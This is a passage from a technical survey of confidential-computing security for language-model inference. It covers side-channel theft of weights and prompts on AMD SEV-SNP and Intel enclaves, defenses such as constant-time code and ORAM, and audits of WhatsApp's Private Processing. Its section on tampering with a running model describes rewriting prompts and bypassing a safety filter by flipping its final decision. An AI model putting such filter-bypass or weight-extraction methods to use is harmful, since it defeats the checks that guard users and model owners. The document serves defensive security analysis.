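Protected transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU because the system used only one processor core to encrypt each GPU's data. At that rate, loading the 400-gigabyte model onto eight GPUs would take about five seconds if storage could supply the data fast enough. Protecting the weights on a GPU therefore adds little overhead for most services, provided that someone tunes the software.

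### HyperTheft's working substitutes

Some attacks on models don't need the data key. Many neural networks run entirely on the CPU, where a hostile host can watch for repeated ciphertext. Yuan, Liu and colleagues used these repetitions in *HyperTheft* (2024) to build working substitutes for a network's weights.

A network writes many intermediate results to the same addresses as it runs. These results depend on the weights, and some repeat, partly because functions such as ReLU turn many different inputs into zero. The host records a 1 when a write repeats the previous ciphertext at that address and a 0 when it doesn't.

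This record isn't detailed enough to reveal each weight, and getting even a few wrong can ruin a network. But very different weights can perform the same task, so the attacker only needs a set that works. Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to produce one:

1. The attacker collects data of the same general type as the victim's, such as photographs, and trains small networks on many simple tasks.
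2. The attacker runs those networks and records which writes would produce repeated ciphertexts.
3. The second network learns to turn each record into weights that perform the matching task.
4. The attacker feeds it a record from the victim and gets weights for a substitute network.

One run of the victim was enough for a two-class task. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's structure or send it any queries. The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report that the substitutes scored between 77% and 97% on test data, compared with 90% to 98% for the original networks.

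Most of the tests had two classes, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The largest had 10 classes. In one of those tests, a very simple substitute scored only 68% to 73%, but combining the votes of 21 substitutes raised this to 91% to 94%.

The target models were also small by current standards, mainly image classifiers plus a network that predicted stock prices. For the one transformer (the type of network behind language models), the researchers recovered only some layers and assumed the rest were public. They also simulated most of the ciphertext records, because SEV-Step didn't yet work with the firmware they needed.

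The method doesn't extend easily to a large language model because it needs one run and one substitute for each class, and a model that chooses among 128,256 tokens has far too many classes. An attacker who wants the exact weights would do better to steal the data key.

A rough substitute model can still help with other attacks. Yuan and colleagues started from the stolen weights, queried the victim model, and matched its accuracy with about 15% as many queries as it had training examples. Starting from scratch took at least 80% as many.

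### CipherSteal's recovered images

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same leak to recover a network's inputs. The attack first turns the ciphertext record into a partial image, then fills in the rest using a model of what realistic images look like. The researchers tested it on 13 networks with image and video inputs. The success rate was above 90% in about half of more than 100 settings.

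The recovered images looked the same as the originals but didn't match them pixel for pixel. That is enough to violate a patient's privacy if the input is a medical scan. The researchers also recovered images from networks still in training and used those images to train copies of the networks. One copy agreed with the original network more than 98% of the time.

Ciphertext hiding stops a host from carrying out either attack in software, but blocking page moves does not. EPYC chips older than Zen 5 lack ciphertext hiding, so they remain exposed.

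Running the network on a confidential GPU should also defeat both attacks. The intermediate results then stay in GPU memory, which the host can't read, and the data crossing the shared buffer don't produce repeated ciphertext.

### Weights from activation functions

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered the weights of a small neural network in Intel's SGX almost exactly. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result to an activation function. Many activation functions call a standard routine for exponentials, which takes a shortcut when its input is very large or very small. By single-stepping the program, a hostile host can see whether the routine took the shortcut.

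Suppose a neuron has one input x and computes wx + b, where w is the weight and b is the bias. The routine takes one shortcut at 88 and above, and another at −88 and below. The attacker tries different inputs and finds that the first shortcut begins at x = 43 and the second at x = −45. This gives two equations:

43w + b = 88

−45w + b = −88

Subtracting them gives 88w = 176, so w = 2 and b = 2.

This approach recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer of a network with 11 inputs. After an initial calibration, about 20 runs for each value brought the average error below 1%, although a few values were much further off. It recovered only part of the deeper layers, because an attacker can't choose those layers' inputs directly.

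They argue that the method should apply to SEV-SNP, since SEV-Step provides the same type of single-stepping. But the method requires sending the network arbitrary numbers, some of them very large. Users of a language model can send only text, so the attack would be much harder against one.

The choice of machine-learning library also matters. The four functions that Spielman and colleagues checked in the standard version of TensorFlow didn't leak in this way, but one function in PyTorch did. A second PyTorch function was safe only if the processor reported support for certain fast instructions. On SGX, the host can falsify that report, just as Wilke and colleagues hid AES instructions from an SEV-SNP guest.

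A related attack recovers a network's design, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues single-stepped networks in SGX and timed each instruction. They recovered the designs with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the library. Knowing the design makes it easier to steal the weights.

### Shielding only part of a model

Some developers want to protect a model on a machine whose GPU has no confidential mode. They could run the whole model on the CPU, but a large model would be very slow. Several research systems instead give the GPU a scrambled copy of the weights and keep the secret needed to use it in a small protected program on the CPU.

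The protected program also has to hide the numbers it sends to the GPU. It adds random noise m to its data a, and the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W:

(a + m)W = aW + mW.

The program subtracts mW to get the correct result, aW. But calculating mW for fresh noise m takes as much work as the multiplication it sent to the GPU. To save time, the program prepares a few noise patterns and their products with W in advance, then mixes them in random proportions.

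Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. Suppose there is only one noise pattern, (1, 2), and the program multiplies it by a new random number r each time. It hides the data (a₁, a₂) by sending a₁ + r and a₂ + 2r. An attacker who doubles the first number and subtracts the second gets

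2(a₁ + r) − (a₂ + 2r) = 2a₁ − a₂.

The noise has disappeared. Real systems use more patterns, but an attacker who sees enough messages can work out how to cancel them. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secret order in which one system had shuffled its weights. The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and they showed that it also works on models with 405 billion parameters.

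The same shortcut undermines a method for detecting false GPU results, in which the protected program mixes test computations with known results into the real work. If the program builds the tests from a few fixed patterns, an attacker can recognize them, return the correct results for them and falsify everything else.

These attacks work even if the processor's protection is perfect, so AMD can't fix them. A developer should use a confidential GPU if one is available, or accept the overhead of generating fresh noise.

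### Tampering with a running model

An attacker who can write to a guest's memory may be more interested in changing a model's behavior than in copying it. Researchers have demonstrated the necessary access to SEV-SNP guests, but their tests mostly targeted passwords, keys and operating systems:

| Target | What an attacker could do | Closest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Damage the model or replace it | Heckler disrupted the training of a small network that the researchers had modified |
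| Prompts | Add, remove or rewrite instructions | WeSee changed arbitrary data in a guest's kernel |
| Filters | Let through a request that the filter rejected | CacheWarp, StackWarp and Heckler reversed password checks |
| Logs | Delete or falsify records | WeSee opened a root shell |

Prompts are probably the easiest to change. They pass through the guest's memory as ordinary text, and one added sentence can alter the response. An attacker might also change the developer's hidden instructions, which would affect every user.

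A safety filter often ends with a yes-or-no decision, much like a password check. An attacker should be able to bypass the filter by changing that one result, but would have to find the right moment to do it.

Changing weights in a way that benefits an attacker is harder. According to Yuan and colleagues, about 10 well-chosen bit flips can make some networks useless. They used HyperTheft's substitute networks to choose target weights, and between 93% and 99% of those weights were also critical in the original network. But they didn't flip any bits in a protected guest. Making a model behave normally except in situations the attacker chooses would take more planning.

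Once the guest has sent the weights to the GPU, changing the copy in the guest's memory has no effect unless the guest sends them again. But an attacker with full control of the guest could make the GPU load different weights, because the GPU accepts commands from the guest.

Attestation would not reveal any of these changes, because the guest loads the weights and receives the prompts after it has started. A program can check the weight file against a known hash when loading it, but that check can't detect later changes. The developer also can't rely on logs from a compromised guest, since the attacker could alter them before they leave the machine.

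## Writing software that hides its memory accesses

AMD usually tells programmers to remove side channels from their own code, and Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel's threat model for TDX also leaves these leaks to developers. Following this advice barely slows some parts of a language model, but it can make other parts dozens of times slower.

### Constant-time code

Programmers who write constant-time code keep secrets out of branches and memory addresses. They also avoid instructions whose duration depends on their inputs, such as some divisions.

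Suppose a program uses a secret number to look up a value in a table:

```
i = secret number
x = table[i]
```

The address in the second line depends on the secret, so the host may be able to work out i from page faults or cache timing. The safe version reads all n entries:

```
x = 0
for j from 0 to n - 1:
    mask = all ones if j equals i, otherwise all zeros
    x = x OR (table[j] AND mask)
```

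If the table contains 7, 3, 9 and 4, and i is 2 (counting from 0), the mask is all ones only for the 9. The other entries become 0, so x ends up as 9. The program reads the same four addresses in the same order whatever i is.

The program must also calculate the mask without a branch. Processors have conditional-move instructions for this, but a compiler can turn the calculation into a branch. Developers therefore need to check the compiled program as well as its source code.

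### Masking repeated values

On chips without ciphertext hiding, constant-time code can still leak through repeated ciphertext, as in the earlier example of swapping two numbers.

*Cipherfix* describes a tool that XORs a secret with a new random mask each time a program writes it to memory. Suppose a program writes the number 5 twice, first with a mask of 3 and then with a mask of 6. It stores 5 ⊕ 3 = 6 the first time and 5 ⊕ 6 = 3 the second. The host sees two different ciphertexts and can't tell that the number stayed the same. The program keeps the current mask in a separate buffer and applies it again to recover the 5.

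Masking every write would be very slow, so the tool first finds the writes that involve secrets. It marks the secret data and follows it through each instruction, a method called taint tracking. If the program adds a secret to a public number, for example, the tool marks the result as secret too. It then rewrites the compiled program, so developers don't need to recompile their libraries.

On a third-generation EPYC chip, 16 mostly cryptographic test programs took between 2.4 and 17.5 times as long on average, depending on the version of the tool and how it generated random numbers. The fastest version is also the least secure, because its one-byte masks have only 256 possible values and can start to repeat after about 16 writes. The researchers generally recommend a version with wider masks, which made the programs take 5.3 times as long with a fast random number generator.

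*Zebrafix* (Pätschke, Wichelmann and Eisenbarth, 2025) uses counters instead of random masks. Each 16-byte block holds up to 8 bytes of data and an 8-byte counter that goes up with every write, so a block's contents don't repeat until the program has written to it 2⁶⁴ times. The test programs took 1.3 times as long on average, compared with 4.2 times in the published results for a balanced version of Cipherfix on the same programs.

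The counters increased memory use about fivefold. The tool also works only when developers compile a program from source code, and it can't process the hand-written assembly common in fast cryptographic libraries.

### Oblivious RAM

Reading a whole table for every lookup gets slower as the table grows. Oblivious RAM (ORAM), which Signal's code uses, reads only a small part of the table each time and keeps moving the data.

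A common design stores blocks of data in a tree, with a few blocks at each branching point. It assigns every block to a random leaf and keeps the block somewhere on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf. To look up the word "Hello", the program does the following:

1. It finds the word's current leaf in a list called the position map. Suppose this is leaf 3.
2. It reads every block on the path to leaf 3 and picks out the one for "Hello".
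3. It assigns "Hello" to a new random leaf, such as leaf 6.
4. It writes the path back, with "Hello" at a point that also lies on the path to leaf 6. If there is no room, "Hello" waits in a small temporary store called the stash.

The next request for "Hello" reads the path to leaf 6. The host sees the program read two random paths and can't tell whether it looked up one word twice or two different words.

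In a confidential VM, the host can also trace accesses to the stash and the position map. The program therefore scans the whole stash on every access and keeps a large position map in a smaller ORAM.

### What a lookup costs

A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens can use a tree with 131,072 leaves and 18 levels. If each node holds four blocks, a lookup reads 72 blocks, writes them back, and does some work on the position map. A full scan reads 128,256 blocks.

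The real saving is much smaller. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for hiding lookups in a model's embedding table. Its tests ran GPT-2 medium, an older language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, inside Intel's SGX. Processing a 256-token prompt took 184 milliseconds with ordinary lookups.

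The estimates below for 128,256 tokens assume that rows stay the same size, that the time for a full scan grows in proportion to the vocabulary, and that ORAM's time grows with the square of the vocabulary's logarithm:

| Method | Extra time with 50,257 tokens | Estimate for 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 351 milliseconds | 900 milliseconds |
| Path ORAM | 3,172 milliseconds | 3,700 milliseconds |
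| Circuit ORAM | 67 milliseconds | 79 milliseconds |
| Calculating each row | 6 milliseconds | About the same, if the same network is large enough |

Path ORAM was slower than scanning the whole table. Its software has to search a 150-block stash repeatedly and can process only one lookup at a time. Circuit ORAM moves fewer blocks into its stash, which needs room for only 10.

The fastest method removes the table and calculates each row instead. It applies a set of hash functions to the token's number, then feeds the results into a small neural network that outputs the row, performing the same operations for every token. The method requires retraining the model, and it made GPT-2's predictions slightly worse, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 14.6 to 15.0.

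### Oblivious tokenizers

The tokenizer is harder to protect because it makes many lookups for each token. Hornetz and colleagues put the Llama 3.2 vocabulary in an oblivious table and tested it on 100,000 tokens of text, using a desktop processor rather than a confidential VM. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but still only microseconds per token. They consider this acceptable for short prompts because running the model takes much longer.

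The table's entries must all be the same size, so shorter entries save memory but exclude longer tokens. The longest Llama token is 128 bytes. Limiting entries to 16 bytes would exclude only 0.045% of the tokens in a large collection of text, whereas an 8-byte limit would exclude 10%.

*OTRO* calls this approach impractical for a production service. In its own version, built with Circuit ORAM, the tokenizer ran 19.3 times slower, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of a response. On a GPU, the tokenizer ran 632 times slower, because GPUs handle its many branches badly.

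They instead used an older design called square-root ORAM, which keeps the table in shuffled order with some dummy entries. Each lookup reads one place in the table. If the program has already read the entry it needs, it takes that entry from the stash and reads a dummy from the table, so the host never sees it read the same place twice. After a set number of lookups, the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow.

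A tokenizer never changes its tables, so it can use one copy while reshuffling others. The researchers kept 29 copies for Llama 3.1 and reshuffled them while the GPU processed earlier parts of the prompt. They tested this in a TDX guest with an H100:

- With 2,000-word prompts, the wait for the first token was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long for three of the four models.
- With 100,000-word prompts, the extra wait disappeared for those three models. The fourth, a small version of Gemma 3, ran too quickly on the GPU to hide the reshuffling.
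- The extra copies took up between 1.2 and 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

The host can still see a prompt's length. In a collection of 20,000 real prompts, knowing the exact length narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about 47 equally likely prompts. Also knowing the exact number of lookups narrowed them to about three, so the researchers added dummy lookups to hide that number.

The lookup code also has one secret-dependent branch, because it was designed against a host that sees only memory accesses. A host that can single-step an SEV-SNP guest and read its performance counters can also follow branches, so a version for SEV-SNP servers would need to remove this one.

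It may be simpler to run the tokenizer on the user's device, as Umar and colleagues assume. Developers often publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep its weights secret. The server would then receive token IDs instead of text, though it would still have to hide the embedding lookups.

### The rest of the network

Most of a standard language model already accesses memory in a fixed pattern. Matrix multiplication, attention and normalization use the same addresses for any two prompts of the same length. To choose the most likely next token safely, the software must also scan the model's outputs in a fixed pattern, but Umar and colleagues found that this added less than 0.4% to the time needed to generate a response.

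Whether an activation function leaks information about its inputs depends on how the software implements it. A simple ReLU program checks whether each number is negative and branches accordingly, while a vector instruction does the same job without branching. Spielman and colleagues recovered weights from exponential routines that took shortcuts for some inputs, so Umar and colleagues generalize too far when they consider softmax and GELU safe because they are fixed mathematical formulas.

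Some features deliberately make the amount or location of the work depend on the input:

| Feature | What the host may learn | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | Which neurons are active | Load the weights for every neuron |
| Mixture of experts | Which parts of the network process each token | Run every part |
| Early exit | How many layers the input needed | Run every layer |
| Variable response length | How many tokens the model generated | Pad responses to a few standard lengths |

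Hiding these patterns loses much of the speed that the first three features provide. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its smaller networks, called experts. If it normally uses two of eight experts, running all eight to hide which ones it chose would take four times as much computation in those layers.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes training a decoder to turn records of which experts a model chose back into text. The experiments assumed that the attacker already had the records. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that an attacker can get them on a CPU by removing the experts' pages from memory and later checking which ones the model has loaded again. An SEV-SNP host could probably use page faults instead, because each expert's weights fill many pages.

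*GATEBLEED* (2025) used timing to identify which of two experts a model had chosen, with 100% accuracy. But one expert had at least eight more layers than the other, which made them easier to distinguish than experts of equal size.

Keeping the experts on one confidential GPU would hide their memory accesses from the host. If a model's experts run on several machines, the traffic between those machines could still reveal which experts the model uses.

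Early exit lets a model stop before its last layer when its confidence in the answer is already high. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes how manipulating the choice of exit can leak a user's input.

Research defenses don't always cover the whole neural network. *TENNOR* (2026) hides memory accesses that depend on values inside a network running in a TDX guest, but it doesn't hide which of the network's inputs are nonzero.

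### Finding leaks automatically

Developers can't reliably find all these leaks by reading code. Wilke warns that even experts make mistakes when writing constant-time code, especially when the host can single-step the program.

Some tools, including Cipherfix's taint tracking and a checker that Pätschke and colleagues built to find repeated writes to the same address, run a program and record its behavior. They can miss leaks in code that doesn't run during the test. Ten runs with random inputs were enough for most of the programs in *Cipherfix*, but one RSA implementation needed 20 because its execution varied more. The repeated-write checker also doesn't distinguish dangerous repeats from harmless ones, so a developer has to examine each repeat it finds.

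Other tools analyze possible values without relying on particular test runs. CipherH, for instance, checks whether two successive writes of a secret variable could contain different values. Pätschke and colleagues point out that this check misses some leaks. If a program fills a buffer with zeros and then writes a secret to it, an unchanged ciphertext reveals that the secret is zero, even though the program wrote the secret only once.

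SNPeek works on whole applications and can show developers which leaks matter most. But a low score shows only that its models failed on those recordings, and a different model might succeed.

A guest could also try to detect an attack in progress. Hornetz and colleagues suggest monitoring the guest for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. They haven't tested this, and the guest would need performance counters that the host can't falsify.

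### Attacks that oblivious code can't stop

All these methods assume that the host can observe the guest but not change it, so they don't stop attacks such as StackWarp and CacheWarp, which corrupt the guest's execution. An oblivious tokenizer also can't protect a prompt from a host that has corrupted the RMP and can read the guest's memory directly.

Users also depend on attestation to know that a service runs the oblivious version of its software. A host that can forge an attestation report could claim to run an oblivious tokenizer while sending every prompt to an ordinary one.

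## What an AI developer or user can verify and must trust

An AI company can promise that nobody, including its own staff, can read what users send to its model. To test that promise, a user would need to know what software receives the data and who could tamper with the machine it runs on. Attestation provides much better evidence about the software than about who could tamper with the machine.

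### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them or summarize them on its ordinary servers. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a service that sends messages to SEV-SNP guests when a user asks for AI help. The guests run language models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

Before the phone sends anything, it checks the guest's attestation report, including whether the firmware meets the minimum versions that Meta writes into the app. It also checks that the guest's software appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, so that Meta can't quietly deploy a special version. The connection request goes through a relay run by a third company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address. An anonymous token shows that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without identifying them.

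The relay and token are meant to stop an insider who has compromised one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. Suppose the service has 1,000 servers, one is compromised, and each request goes to a random server. A person who makes 100 requests has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of reaching the compromised server at least once. This protects one person fairly well, but the insider still receives one request in every thousand and may be able to tell from the messages who wrote them.

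Meta distrusts its insiders, suppliers and other users, but treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. It notes that AMD excludes side channels such as Prime+Probe from its threat model, and says that other controls, and sometimes software design, can address them. Against physical attacks, it relies on memory encryption, data-center security and the anonymous routing. It acknowledges that the H100's NVLink connections are unencrypted, but is somewhat reassured by their speed and the lack of commercial equipment for recording their traffic. Intel and AMD could have made a similar argument about DDR5 memory before the TEE.fail researchers built a cheap device to record its traffic.

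The paper overstates the RMP's protection when it says that denial of service is the "main remaining attack vector" for a malicious hypervisor. StackWarp and RMPocalypse both let the hypervisor do far more than deny service. Elsewhere, the paper acknowledges that researchers have bypassed this kind of protection from the host.

Some data also leave the guest by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users turn searching off.

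### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the service before its launch. Trail of Bits's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16.

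Several of the worst problems were in the guest's software, not AMD's chips. After the Secure Processor had measured the guest, the guest loaded a configuration file from the host. An insider could have added a line to this file that made the guest run the insider's own program with full privileges, and the attestation report would still have shown the expected hash. The guest also accepted unmeasured tables describing the server's hardware, so a false table could have described a device that was allowed to read and write the guest's memory. Meta now restricts what the file can contain and checks the tables against a measured value.

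Other mistakes were in the checks themselves:

- The phone believed the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could pass as new.
- The phone didn't require a fresh report. An attacker who broke into one guest once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely.
- The guest didn't verify the GPU's attestation. An insider could have attached a fake GPU that recorded the data before passing it to a real one.
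- The hypervisor could give the guest extra network connections, through which private data might escape.

Meta fixed all of these too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the problems were gaps in implementation, not fundamental flaws in confidential computing. That fairly describes what the team found, but they couldn't have found most of the chip flaws, because the audit didn't cover AMD's firmware or physical attacks.

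The unresolved findings matter more for this report. Hess and colleagues warned that a host might recover users' text by watching the tokenizer's memory accesses. They didn't try the attack and rated the issue informational, their lowest rating, and Meta left it unresolved. A year later, TDXRay recovered whole prompts from a different tokenizer on Intel's hardware, so the rating now looks too low. The auditors suggested, among other fixes, running the tokenizer on the phone, which should be practical for Meta because it already controls the app. Anyone watching the network could also still see the length of the model's responses.

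The phone didn't check which chip had signed the report, either. Keys extracted from early SEV-SNP chips are available online, and the auditors found that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Meta responded by publishing digests of all its chip certificates in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can now check the log for chips known to be compromised, but they can't tell whether someone has secretly extracted the key from another listed chip.

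Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log included chip identities. That judgment was easier to defend in mid-2025, before Shen and Qin's software-only attack and DDRop's cheap interposer.

### Who checks the app

WhatsApp checks attestation reports for its users. Meta writes the app and doesn't publish its source code. Users can export a record of their requests, including the attestation details, for a researcher to examine, but the same app produces that record.

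Researchers can also inspect the guest's software, because Meta has committed to releasing the binaries listed in the log. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. When Hess and colleagues finished their review, nobody outside Meta could rebuild the complete guest from source code and confirm that the result matched the released file. Without a reproducible build, researchers have to look for hidden behavior in the compiled program, which is much harder.

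Cloudflare signed each log entry separately, so it could have shown different researchers different histories. The auditors recommended including a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that two people who agreed on the latest entry would know they agreed on all the earlier ones. Meta replied that an attack would require two companies to cooperate, and that future versions would depend less on trusting either. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in anything it hasn't opened to inspection, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

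### Anthropic's design and the large clouds

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out principles for a confidential inference service but doesn't describe one in operation. It names SEV-SNP, Intel's technologies and Amazon's Nitro System as possible foundations, with the H100 as an example of a confidential GPU. The user, the model's owner and the cloud provider each treat the other two as potential attackers. An attacker may control everything outside the protected environment.

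The paper classes cache side channels and physical access as "systemic" risks, meaning risks that come with the hardware. It says some of these may fall outside the threat model and recommends watching for disclosures and patching promptly. It also says that protected environments disable counters and other monitoring features. This wasn't true of SEV-SNP before Zen 5, which a developer would miss by following the paper's general description without checking the particular chip.

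The design also addresses a problem that WhatsApp's auditors encountered. If the model's owner alone builds the guest's software, users can't be sure it doesn't copy their prompts, and if the cloud provider builds it, the owner can't be sure it doesn't copy the weights. The paper's preferred solution is to let all parties read the code and reproduce the build.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing to developers who want to build such a service. Customers can't tell much from a product's name about which attacks it stops, and all three companies ran guests without ciphertext hiding when Yan and colleagues checked. Developers therefore need to check the settings of the machine they are using.

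### What the attestation report shows

The report covers more settings than many customers check:

| What the customer wants to know | What the attestation report shows |
|---|---|
| What software the guest started with | A hash of the guest's firmware, kernel, startup files and initial processor state |
| Which firmware and microcode the chip runs | Version numbers, which the customer should compare with the certificate |
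| Whether the host may debug the guest | A launch policy setting |
| Whether SMT is on | A platform setting |
| Whether ciphertext hiding is on | A platform setting, plus a launch policy setting that can require it |
| Whether the host may move or swap pages | A launch policy setting |
| Whether the alias check finished | A platform setting, which covers only the check at boot |
| Whether the host may read RAPL power data | A launch policy setting |
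| Whether performance-counter virtualization is on | No setting of its own |
| What boot firmware and operating system the host runs | Nothing |
| Whether someone has broken into the guest since it started | Nothing |
| Where the server is and who can touch it | Nothing |

The Secure Processor includes the guest's firmware, which starts the virtual machine, in the hash, but not the host's BIOS, which starts the physical server. Fabricked used a modified BIOS, and nothing in the attestation report would have identified it.

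According to Asad and colleagues, the report also lists three firmware versions: the one now running, the one used to derive the signing key, and the oldest one to which the server can return. Suppose these are 12, 11 and 10. The server is running version 12 but still signs with the key for version 11, perhaps because the operator hasn't finished switching over, and it could return to version 10. A customer who needs the fix in version 12 should refuse this report and wait for one signed with the version 12 key.

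The newest report format also lists which fixes were active when the guest started and which are active now. This helps when AMD fixes a flaw without changing a version number.

A customer normally discovers a wrong measurement only after the guest has started. To keep such a guest from starting, the customer can sign the expected measurement and launch policy in advance. The Secure Processor then refuses to complete the launch if either doesn't match. This check doesn't protect against a host that can fake what the Secure Processor measures or forge a report with a stolen key.

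A setting in the attestation report is useful only if the customer's software checks it. In early 2025, WhatsApp's clients didn't require ciphertext hiding, restricted power readings or a completed alias check. After an audit, Meta enforced the recommended settings for debugging, migration agents and SMT. It said its kernel didn't yet support the other launch policy settings the auditors wanted.

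### Waiting for a patch

Customers can't require a fix that cloud operators haven't installed. Two of the attacks described earlier show how long that can take:

| Step | StackWarp | Mior |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tell AMD | March 2025 | Not reported |
| AMD's first fix | Microcode, July 14, 2025 | SEV firmware, August 12, 2026 |
| Server makers receive platform firmware | June to December 2025 | Planned for December 2026 |
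| The attack becomes public | January 15, 2026 | November 2026 |

Server makers had the firmware update for StackWarp before the attack became public, but not the one for Mior. During the 10 months that StackWarp stayed private, customers didn't know about the flaw, but most potential attackers probably didn't either. In both cases, operators still had to test and install the resulting BIOS updates.

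If a customer raises the minimum version on the day of an announcement, there may be no available server that meets it, but waiting leaves data exposed to a published attack. For a service with many servers, it makes sense to send the most sensitive work only to patched machines and raise the minimum for everything else as the update spreads. The owner of valuable weights can also stop releasing the decryption key to unpatched servers, though guests that are already running will still have the weights in memory.

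Meta says it will consider turning Private Processing off if a vulnerability weakens it and no fix is close. Shutting down the service is the safest response to an attack like Mior, since no setting in the guest can prevent it, but users have to leave that decision to Meta.

Vendors sometimes give large customers a fix before announcing the flaw, if the customers agree to keep it confidential. Meta installs such fixes as soon as possible but may then have to delay releasing the patched software to researchers, typically for up to 90 days. During that period, users get a safer guest that outsiders can't inspect. Hess and colleagues suggested that an independent firm review the changes privately and publish its conclusion.

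### Are excluded attacks vulnerabilities?

In AMD's view, a researcher who demonstrates a side channel that its threat model excludes has confirmed a documented limit, not found a vulnerability. AMD has a good case. Caches and page tables are shared by design, hiding all traces of their use would add a lot of overhead, and a vendor should be able to sell a product that solves part of a problem if it accurately describes which part.

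Hornetz and colleagues object that the exclusion shifts the burden to application developers, who lack practical tools to measure leaks, let alone remove them. Customers also buy a confidential VM specifically to keep data from the operator, who is best placed to use these side channels.

When AMD accepts a vulnerability, it assigns an identifier and usually releases a fix with a version number that customers can require. If AMD classes a leak as out of scope, it gives developers advice about constant-time code, and they have nothing to check in the attestation report.

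The set of attacks AMD defends against has also changed. AMD says ciphertext hiding and performance-counter virtualization address some of SNPeek's techniques, although it places all of those techniques outside its threat model. The exclusions therefore seem to reflect what AMD can practically prevent at a given time, and customers should expect them to differ between processor generations.

AMD's description of its own product is mostly accurate. The more serious problem arises when another company builds a service on that product and leaves AMD's exclusions out of its own promise. Meta's engineers plainly read those exclusions, since their paper cites them. But the central promise to WhatsApp users is that sharing messages with the service doesn't make them available to Meta or anyone else, with no exception for side channels. An ordinary user has no reason to check AMD's documentation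 for such an exception.

### Hiding prompts from the provider

The protection a confidential VM gives depends on who the attacker is and what they want. It is hardest to verify when a company uses the VM to hide users' prompts from itself, because the company owns the servers, writes the software that runs in the VM and often supplies the program that checks the attestation report.

On an ordinary server, an employee with administrator access can read prompts with standard tools, and a careless logging setting can save them. A well-built confidential VM still helps, because the employee has to mount a deliberate attack. Private Processing also keeps no messages after a session ends, so a later intruder can't find them there. These measures protect well against curiosity and mistakes, but a company determined to read its users' prompts could still do so through one of the attacks described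 earlier.

### Hiding weights from a cloud host

A developer who rents servers to run a model has more control than a chatbot's user because the developer writes both the guest's software and the rules for releasing the decryption key. It can refuse Milan chips, require ciphertext hiding and keep the key service outside the cloud provider's control.

The developer also has to stop accepting the hashes of guest images that turn out to be flawed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which the host keeps a copy of an old guest image with a known flaw. Starting that image produces a genuine attestation report with a hash the developer once approved. If the hash is still on the developer's list, the key service releases the key to a guest that the host knows how to break into.

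On the other hand, the developer has more to lose from a single failure. A thief who copies the weights once has them for good, while a compromised server exposes only the prompts that pass through it until someone discovers the problem.

### Defending weights against a state

The top two of RAND's security levels for model weights, SL4 and SL5, cover attackers from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states. SEV-SNP alone doesn't provide the physical protection that RAND requires at these levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing there, with further conditions:

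- The protected environment has to generate the weights' encryption key and keep it inside.
- The developer has to specify, audit and sign the code in advance, and confirm that it uses the weights only for the intended work.
- At SL5, RAND also recommends employing experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

The condition about the key is hard to meet on SEV-SNP because a guest loses its memory when it stops. A key service inside a confidential VM must therefore stay running or have a safe way to recover its keys after a restart.

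SEV-SNP could still be one layer of defense at these levels if the developer controls physical access to the building. It would then mainly serve to reduce the number of the developer's own staff who can reach the weights. For models that need SL4 or above, the white paper suggests that even the owner might have no direct access from the start of training.

### Splitting trust

A developer can avoid depending on one company by splitting a secret between two. Suppose the key to the model weights is 1011. The developer picks a random number, 0110, and gives it to one company's key service. The developer then XORs that number with the key and gives the result, 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101, to the other company's service. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but a guest that receives both can compute 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011.

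Splitting the key between two services protects it in storage and prevents a corrupt employee at one service from releasing it alone, but it doesn't protect the key once both halves reach the guest. If both services apply the same test to the attestation report, a forged report that passes one will pass the other. The split works better if the services require different evidence. For example, one could check the report while the other accepts only servers that its own staff have inspected.

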